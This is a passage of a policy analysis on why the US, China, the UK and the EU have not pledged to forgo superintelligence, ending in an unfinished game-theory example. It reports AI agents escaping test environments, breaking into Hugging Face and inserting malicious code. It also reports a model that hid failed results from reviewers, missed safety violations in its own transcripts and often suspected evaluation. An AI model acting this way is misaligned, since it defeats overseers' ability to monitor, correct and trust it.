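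Neither government accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become, and neither agreed to slow down. They also have no shared definition of superintelligence, so they could not tell whether a system fell under a ban. Xi's statements still amount to a principle of human control. Trump refused in his APEC speech, then softened his position a day later by promising guardrails that he has yet to describe.

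### Why warnings are easier to accept than renunciation

Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", because America intended to stay ahead in any case. Much of the appeal of such agreements is that a state can set up a hotline without closing a laboratory or cancelling an order for chips, whereas a promise not to build superintelligence could require both.

Cheating would also do far more harm under a pledge to forgo superintelligence than under a hotline agreement. If China failed to report an incident, the United States would know about as little as it did before the hotline existed. If the strongest claims about the race are true, the United States might never recover if it kept its pledge while China secretly built superintelligence. Governments can therefore accept a hotline largely on trust, but they would want thorough inspections before agreeing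 to forgo superintelligence.

The two governments can also open a channel while its terms are vague, because officials can decide case by case whether an incident is serious enough for a call. A ban would require them to agree on a definition of superintelligence first, since laboratories would need to know in advance which training runs to cancel.

Rules on military use are harder to keep than Bessent suggested. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. Waiting for a person to approve each step could then lose a battle, and a commander who expected the enemy to drop human approval would be tempted to drop it first. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a person had approved a strike.

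Leaders still have a selfish reason to accept such rules, because no president wants a machine to start a war on his behalf. A leader who feared losing control of superintelligence would have the same reason to forgo it, whatever the other side did. Trump, who had called the fears a hoax in September, showed little sign of thinking this way, though his remark that superintelligence "may be too super" suggests he had become less certain.

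Small agreements might lead to larger ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that the two sides might start with something easy to "build more mutual trust", though he was thinking of farm trade and counted AI among the difficult subjects. The Cold War precedent is only modestly encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972, and they built many more in between. A nine-year wait would be far too long if AI is advancing as quickly as Amodei believes.

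Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in mid-December, which Trump is hosting at his Doral resort in Miami. Trade may take up much of the meeting, since they still have to finalise tariff cuts and decide what happens when their trade truce expires on 10 January. A written text on the guardrails would be the first clear indication of what Trump meant by them.

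## The United Kingdom between a proposed ban and a principle of human control

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the year to reach an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. This is a new priority. In 2025, under Keir Starmer, the government talked about AI mainly as a source of growth.

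### Growth first

Starmer launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote it for the government. Its 50 recommendations covered topics including data centres, computing power, skills and the use of AI in public services.

The plan aimed to make Britain more prosperous. A month after its launch, Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that it would help create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world" and end a decade of slow growth. Britain could achieve these goals without superintelligence.

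The race language was mild. Starmer promised at the launch to "win the global race", but he was describing a contest for investment, in which several countries can do well. The government hoped to host one of the biggest clusters, which implies that it expected other countries to have big clusters too.

Ministers dealt with loss of control separately, mainly through the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Britain had founded the institute in 2023. That year it also hosted the Bletchley Park summit, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

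Britain's plan was a programme for building and adopting AI, but elsewhere the government moved to ban one kind of AI. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), mentions work to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Ministers were therefore willing to ban a type of AI for what it can do, at least where no legitimate business would suffer.

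### A new name and an unsigned declaration

In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, which about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Its stated reason differed from that of Vice President Vance, who had dismissed hand-wringing about safety at the summit. The declaration contained no commitment to forgo superintelligence, so Britain's refusal to sign is weak evidence of its attitude to such a pledge.

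Three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT said the institute would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

The evidence suggests that the government still worried about loss of control after it renamed the Institute. In the same speech, Kyle said the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, he also told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The government later set aside up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI controllable, according to *AI Systems* (2026), Parallel Parliament's record of a Lords debate.

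Labour had gone further in its 2024 election manifesto, which promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complains that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year later, and blames competing priorities.

When asked directly about superintelligence, ministers stressed how much experts disagreed. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, wrote in December 2025 that its possible development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In a Lords answer the following month, the government described both the definition of superintelligence and whether it could be achieved as matters of debate (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This doubt is a poor reason for avoiding a pledge,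 because if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a promise not to build it would give up nothing.

### Sobel's bill

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, shortly before the public learned that AI agents had broken out of their tests. On 7 September the government published a written statement on AI (HCWS314), which listed no bill on frontier models. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced his own, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

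ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a UK ban as a first step toward an international agreement.

Sobel argued for restraint in patriotic terms. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes him telling MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He urged them to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. On this view, a country shows strength by refusing to build a machine that could overrule its government.

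The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. It does not mention the system's intelligence.

Like the second test in the American bill to ban superintelligence, this test avoids comparing a machine's intelligence with people's. But it does not match the usual meaning of superintelligence. The ban might cover a hacking program that could paralyse the police but do nothing else. It would probably also cover an obedient superintelligence, because the test is what a system could do to the authorities, whatever its makers intend. The draft has no clause lifting the ban once scientists learn to control such systems,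 so in this respect it is stricter than the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

Both bills leave officials to judge how dangerous a system is before it does harm. ControlAI therefore wants the state to act earlier, on three kinds of "precursor".

| Precursor | What it covers | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI, with others to follow if ministers choose | Major suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
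| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it, on pain of up to life in prison |

The ban on automated research would affect companies most, since they already use AI to build AI. Research counts as automated only if the AI substantially shapes the goals or methods and no person has approved them before each material stage, so an engineer could still ask a model to write code. Companies that broke the ban would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved.

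The prohibitions would bind the Crown, so the armed forces and government laboratories could not build superintelligence either. Work would be an offence only if a substantial part of it took place in Britain. A London team that designed a model and trained it in an American data centre might break the law, but a company working wholly abroad would not.

To deal with those companies, the government would have to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to draw in countries that stayed out. Ministers would have to hold at least one international meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year. The domestic ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, regardless of progress in the negotiations. If Parliament passed the bill, Britain would in effect have a restraint pledge backed by criminal penalties.

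### The letter and the government's reply

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and called for "a coalition of the willing". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among them, along with 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They make up roughly one in twenty members of the two Houses, which is substantial support for such a drastic measure but far from enough to pass it.

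The government replied that the bill was "not the right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks.

Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter, asked the government about international talks on superintelligence. In its answer of 28 September, given in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use" and described Britain's work with other countries on testing. It did not mention a ban, which suggests that it preferred these measures. Regulation at the point of use suits a medical chatbot or a recruitment tool, but it is much less suited to loss of control, which could happen before anyone sells the system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face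 in July, for example, were still being tested.

Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, took a position between the two sides. He wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD asking for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He said he was not asking for a ban on innovation. Unlike Sobel, who wanted nobody to build superintelligence, Jones wanted a treaty to govern how companies build it.

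MPs were due to debate Sobel's bill at its second reading on Friday 13 November. Backbench bills share limited debating time on such days, and a single objection can block one that MPs have not debated. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill, but policy did not change that day. Mondaq had judged the bill unlikely to progress much further without government backing, and noted that the next King's Speech, in which the government sets out its legislative programme, was not expected before late 2027.

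### "Britain cannot simply turn AI off"

The government's clearest argument against acting alone came in a dispute over a smaller measure. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that ministers could order an emergency shutdown of AI. Mondaq (2026) describes proposals that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life. Sobel had earlier proposed a similar power. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported him.

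On 11 September the government rejected the idea. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, adding that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that companies had a clear responsibility to make their products safe.

This answer to the peers is only partly right. A power to shut down British data centres would be of little use against a rogue agent attacking a British hospital from servers in another country, but it might stop an agent running in a data centre near London. The peers wanted the power for emergencies at home, so it could be worth having without preventing development abroad.

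The government's argument is stronger against a restraint pledge. The purpose of forgoing superintelligence is to keep it from existing, and Britain can't achieve that by abstaining alone. If an American or Chinese company built a superintelligence and lost control of it, Britain would suffer along with everyone else.

By the same reasoning, though, a state that does not lead, such as Iceland, should lose little by making a pledge. Britain's case is harder because Google DeepMind, one of the few companies at the frontier, has its headquarters in London. A serious pledge would force the company to drop some of its research or move it abroad. If the research moved, Britain would lose jobs and influence while the danger stayed the same. Britain therefore has more to lose from a pledge than most countries, but much less power than the United States to make one effective.

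The UK government also depends on foreign companies for its knowledge of the technology. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the Institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. Because the government relies on companies to volunteer their models, it has a reason not to outlaw what they are trying to build.

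A pledge by such a state could still influence others. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, argues that Britain could lead negotiations on a moratorium, because even the leading countries have no interest in losing control of their military systems. He points to Britain's part in several arms treaties.

Those treaties support his case unevenly. Britain helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty but kept its own nuclear weapons. It gave up its anti-personnel landmines under the Ottawa Treaty, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. That treaty was still worthwhile because every country that stopped laying mines spared some of its own and its neighbours' people. With superintelligence, however, a single country that stayed out could undo the restraint of all the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention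 is the better model because the major powers joined it and accepted inspections.

ControlAI wants a national ban first, as the start of an international one. But Burnham has said that international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If every government takes his view, none will legislate first.

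Vance feared that a country that paused would lose to one that did not. The British spokesperson instead argued that acting alone would not work, which would be true even if nobody were racing. If a government can decline to make a pledge without invoking a race, race framing can't fully explain why pledges are missing. It may still contribute indirectly, since forgoing superintelligence looks futile for Britain partly because Washington and Beijing refuse to stop.

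### The Institute's letter

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He based the warning on a letter written the day before by the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell.

The letter's main concern is recursive self-improvement. AI companies already use AI to develop new models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports two company figures that nobody has independently audited. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

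De Zoete and Burnikell fear that, as AI takes over more of the work, development could speed up and leave less time to assess each model. People would also understand less of what was happening because they had done less of it themselves. The ability to monitor AI would then weaken just as it became more important. Sobel's bill would outlaw this process, which it calls automated research.

"We believe, though remain highly uncertain," the Institute's directors wrote, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were much firmer about the present, saying there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a further judgement, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety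 techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

Its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show why checking is difficult. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed itself. In 85% of runs it suspected that someone was examining it. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

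Burnham also spoke about a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. He said AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not established who was responsible. The attack may have made MPs more willing to listen, but a pledge to forgo superintelligence would do little to stop criminals and hostile states, because they can misuse far weaker AI.

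### Four guardrails and a compact

Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which Burnham wants urgent international agreement:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Verification:** independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
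- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes G20 leaders will adopt these as a "Manchester Compact" at their Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. The Institute is to publish proposals for technical standards before the Miami summit. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the Manchester meeting to act, and the Institute says recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

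Andy Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. This gives him a reason to keep his proposals modest, since a broker who wants both the United States and China to sign will avoid terms that either would reject outright. Trump told the APEC summit in November that he would not allow "globalist regulation". Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists China's ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable as further obstacles.

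The same article compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's work as G20 chair after the 2008 financial crisis, when Brown rallied rich countries behind tighter financial regulation. Unlike Burnham, Brown did not have to persuade governments that the danger was real, because the banks had already failed. Burnham could instead gather a smaller group of willing countries, which might accept stronger terms, but a compact without the United States and China would leave out the two countries where companies are most likely to build superintelligence.

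### What would turn the principle into a pledge

Burnham called for "a line in the sand" and said humans must always retain control over AI systems. His position closely resembles the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Britain had not been among the first to sign in September. It places Britain at the principle of human control on the four-step scale. Burnham has not withdrawn Britain's earlier refusal of a ban.

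A company could build superintelligence while claiming to respect all of Burnham's guardrails. It could publish its risk estimates, report incidents, admit outside experts and promise to cure diseases. The experts could object, but Burnham has not proposed that their objections would stop the project.

The control guardrail comes closest to restraint. If it were a condition for building a system, developers would first have to show that people could detect and correct the system's failures. Given what the Institute says about existing methods, nobody could currently show this for a superintelligence, so the guardrail would work as a ban. A strict reading might rule out some models already on sale, since no one can guarantee that they always do what their developers intend. Burnham presumably means control as an aim, but he has not said what a government should do when a developer can't meet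 it.

In a Lords debate on AI risks, one peer had already asked for the missing commitment, urging the government to "prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil", according to Westminster Brief. A full pledge could read: "The United Kingdom will not build superintelligence, or allow anyone to build it here, until independent scientists agree that people can reliably control it." Unlike the guardrails, this pledge specifies what Britain would forgo and when the restraint would end, and it applies to the state as well as to companies.

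Britain could make a narrower promise about the process that alarmed the Institute by refusing to let AI systems design their successors unless people approved each stage. This would fall short of a restraint pledge, because human researchers might still reach superintelligence by a slower route. But inspectors would find it easier to check how a laboratory works than to decide whether a model is superintelligent.

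Burnham could also offer to forgo superintelligence on condition that the United States and China did the same. That would meet his government's objection that acting alone achieves nothing, and Britain would give up little unless the others accepted. He could make the offer in Miami, before negotiations on the Compact begin.

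## The European Union's mix of regulation and catching up

Burnham's guardrails are only proposals, but the European Union already has a law on the most capable AI models. The AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, which also proposes the bloc's laws, fine companies that break its rules for these models or order them to withdraw a model from the European market. The EU has few companies that build such models and would like more, so the Commission is regulating the leaders in AI while trying to catch up with them.

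### A race that is "far from being over"

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen rejected the idea that Europe was too late to the race at the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025, the day Vance dismissed hand-wringing about safety there. The race was "far from being over" and global leadership was "still up for grabs", she said, as quoted in Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. She also announced a €200 billion investment package, which Khatsenkova (2025) described for Euronews as a bid to catch up with the United States and China. Only €50 billion of it was public money, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Companies were to invest the rest over five years.

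Trump and von der Leyen both talk about a race, but for different purposes. The country in front can use the race as a reason not to slow down, because it might lose its lead, while those behind have to persuade investors that the lead is not decisive. If the first country to build superintelligence would dominate permanently, Europe's position in 2025 was close to hopeless, and extra data centres would hardly have helped. Von der Leyen's optimism makes more sense if countries that are behind can still overtake the leader.

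Von der Leyen expected AI to advance quickly. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that some people expected models to "approach human reasoning within a year's time". She responded by calling for faster European development and wider use of AI.

Two months later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) set the goal of making the EU "a leading AI continent". The word "race" appears once in its 24 pages and nine times in the White House's plan. Most of the text is about what Europe lacks. The EU had less data centre capacity than the United States or China and relied heavily on infrastructure that others controlled. Permits for a new data centre often took more than four years, and only 13.5% of European companies had adopted AI by 2024.

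The Commission mentioned AGI twice in the plan, but not superintelligence or loss of control. The White House did not mention AGI in its plan. The Commission expected the next generation of models to make a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities", and it discussed how to finance companies that would advance the frontier in that direction. Despite its reputation for caution, the EU was more open than Washington about wanting to help build human-level AI. Two mentions do not amount to an AGI programme, but they matter for a pledge to forgo superintelligence because some researchers expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly.

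The Commission wanted to train such models in "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, at least four times as many as its best existing centres had. It planned to invite formal bids by the end of 2025, but The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026) reports that the call opened in July 2026, with €10 billion of public funding for up to seven sites. The five biggest American investors in AI were expected to spend $450 billion in 2026.

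The plan's main promise of restraint applied to making laws rather than building AI. The Commission wrote that, in principle, Europe should gain experience with the AI Act before considering any new AI legislation, and a ban on superintelligence would have been such legislation.

The *Apply AI Strategy* of October 2025, a programme for AI adoption like China's AI Plus guidelines, was even further from the subject. Covington's *European Commission publishes Apply AI Strategy* (2025) describes its three pillars as projects to increase AI use in particular industries, measures for problems those industries share, and a single forum for consulting them. Lewis Silkin's *Apply AI* (2025) explains that the Commission proposed no further AI laws and focused on getting companies and public bodies to use AI, with less reliance on foreign suppliers.

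### Dependence and the "kill switch"

European leaders became more worried about depending on foreign AI in 2026, when the Trump administration abruptly ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. The National reports that the order alarmed European governments and became known as the "kill switch". The phrase here referred to a foreign government's power to cut off AI that Europeans rely on, whereas in Britain it meant a power to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency.

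France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned in August that a foreign power could use such control "to coerce or punish us". He also said gaining the upper hand in AI "potentially means gaining the upper hand everywhere else". The second remark is closer to Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" than anything in the Commission's 2025 plan, though Barrot thought Europe could still catch up.

Even a government that has no hope of winning the race can be reluctant to pledge to forgo superintelligence, because it fears depending on the winner. European leaders might be happy if nobody built superintelligence. But if Europe alone gave it up and an American company built it, Europeans would have to ask the US government for access, assuming people could still control the system.

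### What the AI Act requires

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A separate set of rules covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest of these rules would almost certainly apply to a superintelligence. They cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

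The developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The Act's introductory text includes models that copy themselves or train other models among its examples of systemic risk, and mentions unintended problems of control. By 2024, European lawmakers had therefore considered both loss of control and something close to recursive self-improvement.

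These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies based outside Europe must comply if they offer their models there. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

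### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the law. Signatories must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

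The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, and self-improvement. This is very close to what supporters of a prohibition fear, and it is more precise than anything Trump, Xi or Burnham has said on the subject.

Each signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then tests the model and compares the results with that limit. If the risk is too high, the signatory must reduce it before continuing development or release, which may mean holding back or withdrawing the model. In principle, a signatory could therefore have to stop training a superintelligence it could not control.

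Each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, which weakens the Code. A developer confident in its safety techniques can accept a danger that a more cautious one would reject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

### Why superintelligence remains lawful

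Suppose a company wants to build a superintelligence and sell it in Europe. Under the Act and the Code, it would go through these steps:

1. It starts training without a licence. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computing threshold.
2. It examines the model for systemic risks, including loss of control.
3. It compares the results with its own limits. If it judges the risk acceptable, it records its reasons and continues.
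4. It sends the Commission a report and releases the model. It does not need approval first.
5. The Commission can evaluate the model and order the company to restrict or withdraw it if there is serious evidence of a systemic risk.

None of these steps bans a model for being more intelligent than people. The Act prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that causes serious harm, but it defines them by how people use AI and how that affects others, not by how capable the model is.

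The law also has gaps where superintelligence might first appear. It does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or models built solely for scientific research. It is less clear how far its duties apply to a model that a company keeps for its own use. An American laboratory could build a superintelligence to speed up its own research, never offer it to Europeans, and lose control of it before the Commission had any practical way to intervene.

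A strict regulator might still turn the existing rules into something like a ban. Given what Britain's AI Security Institute says about current methods, a developer would struggle to show that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence was acceptable, and the Commission could keep the model off the European market. The Commission would have to be willing to act against products that Europeans want. According to The National, between 70% and 80% of Europeans use American AI models.

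A restraint pledge would reverse the burden, since at present a company may continue until the Commission has grounds to stop it.

### The Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, saying that complicated rules were harming Europe's competitiveness. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the duties for high-risk uses. The Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply before the technical standards were ready.

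The amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
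| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans covering AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Support for lighter rules had been building since the Paris summit. French President Emmanuel Macron promised there that Europe would "simplify" its approach and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as quoted by DFRLab. The Commission also wanted to make compliance easier, especially for small companies. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates lobbying, complained that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to deregulate (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*).

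Vranken's complaint applies more to everyday uses of AI than to superintelligence. The delay matters to job applicants whom recruitment software wrongly rejects, but it leaves the rules for the most capable models in place. The delay also shows how strongly the competitiveness argument can influence the Commission, which had wanted experience with the Act before writing new AI laws. It then changed the Act before the high-risk duties had begun. A proposal to ban superintelligence would face the same argument. But the EU added new bans while easing other rules, so it has not ruled out prohibitions altogether.

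### Von der Leyen backs a slowdown

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, von der Leyen repeated his phrase "pace the frontier" in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament. She told lawmakers that the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for this and saying it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", and that if the developers were so clear, Europe should be too. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she based her case mainly on hacking, and also cited AI agents that had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code.

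Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes the EU president's position as support for a pause, but she and Amodei had both asked for a slower pace. Even so, she had endorsed a slowdown that Trump was publicly rejecting. She also wanted AI that leaves people in charge, according to *Weniger Tempo bei KI*, a report by the German news agency dpa.

Her proposals were modest. In its summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promises to bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts", and to work with partners such as Canada and Britain on evaluating models, verification and early warning. The Commission had gained the power to withdraw companies' models from the European market six weeks earlier, but here it was offering to help them slow down voluntarily.

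Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, welcomed the unusually direct warnings but told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still lacked "clear red lines" and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. He also asked what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would remain under meaningful human control. The AI Act already lets the Commission order evaluations and withdraw models. But the Commission has not said what evidence would make it do so, and Uuk's criticism is fairer on that point.

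Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected to von der Leyen copying Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale". Relying on the companies' judgement makes the Commission's position vulnerable, because if the same executives later said the danger had passed, the Commission would need its own reasons to disagree.

Neither the *AI Continent Action Plan* nor the Commission's summary of the 2026 speech directly answers the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence. Yet the European Parliament had already acknowledged in a 2017 resolution on robotics that AI might eventually surpass human intellectual capacity. In her 2023 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen quoted a warning from AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. The missing pledge is therefore hard to explain as a failure to consider the danger.

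Five days after the 2026 speech, the Commission and Germany were among the first to sign the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, but France was not. The Commission endorses the principle of human control and supports pacing, which puts it closer to restraint than Washington or Beijing.

### Slowing the leaders and speeding up Europe

Von der Leyen also said in September that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to gain the most value from it. She wanted to use AI in factories, hospitals, farms and energy grids. Soares and Jahangir call this a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. If she is right, the EU could forgo superintelligence and still achieve most of its economic aims. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir, however, that Europe needed enough technical expertise in models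 and hardware to sustain its advantages in applying AI.

At a news conference on industrial AI, however, von der Leyen stressed Europe's weakness. She said that access to the most advanced models was "a question of geopolitical power" and that a Europe reliant on foreign systems would be "at the mercy of others". She admitted that Europe might be behind in building frontier models and said "we need to speed up here", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*. Her special envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%.

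Europe can ask the leaders to slow down while it speeds up without being hypocritical, because a follower can advance a long way before reaching the most dangerous capabilities. But the request gives American officials a reason to suspect that Europe wants time to catch up, much as Beijing suspected that Amodei's plan was meant to hold China back. The EU could answer that suspicion by promising to stop short of superintelligence, while still building more data centres and training better models.

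## Whether racing follows from the payoffs

Vance's worry that an American pause would leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI is a common argument against a restraint pledge. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, quote a similar warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a moratorium by America alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In both arguments, having a rival is the reason a country cannot promise restraint. That conclusion follows only with a further premise about how each side ranks the possible outcomes, and the ranking depends on how dangerous superintelligence is. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to test whether the conclusion follows.

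### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the story that gives the dilemma its name, police question two suspects separately. Each can shorten his sentence by informing on the other, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. If AI competition has the same payoffs, an unenforced promise of restraint is worthless, because each state would break it even if certain that the other would keep it.

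In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, each player prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. For example, two hunters can catch a stag together, but alone each can catch only a hare. Neither wants to abandon the stag unless he suspects that the other will. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone.

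### A worked example

Suppose two equal states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning adds 100 to a state's payoff and losing subtracts 100. Loss of control lowers each state's payoff by 1,000, whichever of them caused it. The chance of losing control is p if one state races and q if both do.

It is reasonable to make q larger than p. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would leave less time for research on controlling AI, encourage secrecy, hinder joint safety work and push developers to loosen restraints.

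The average payoffs are:

- **Both hold back:** 0 for each.
- **One races alone:** 100(1 − p) − 1,000p for the racer, and −100(1 − p) − 1,000p for the state that held back.
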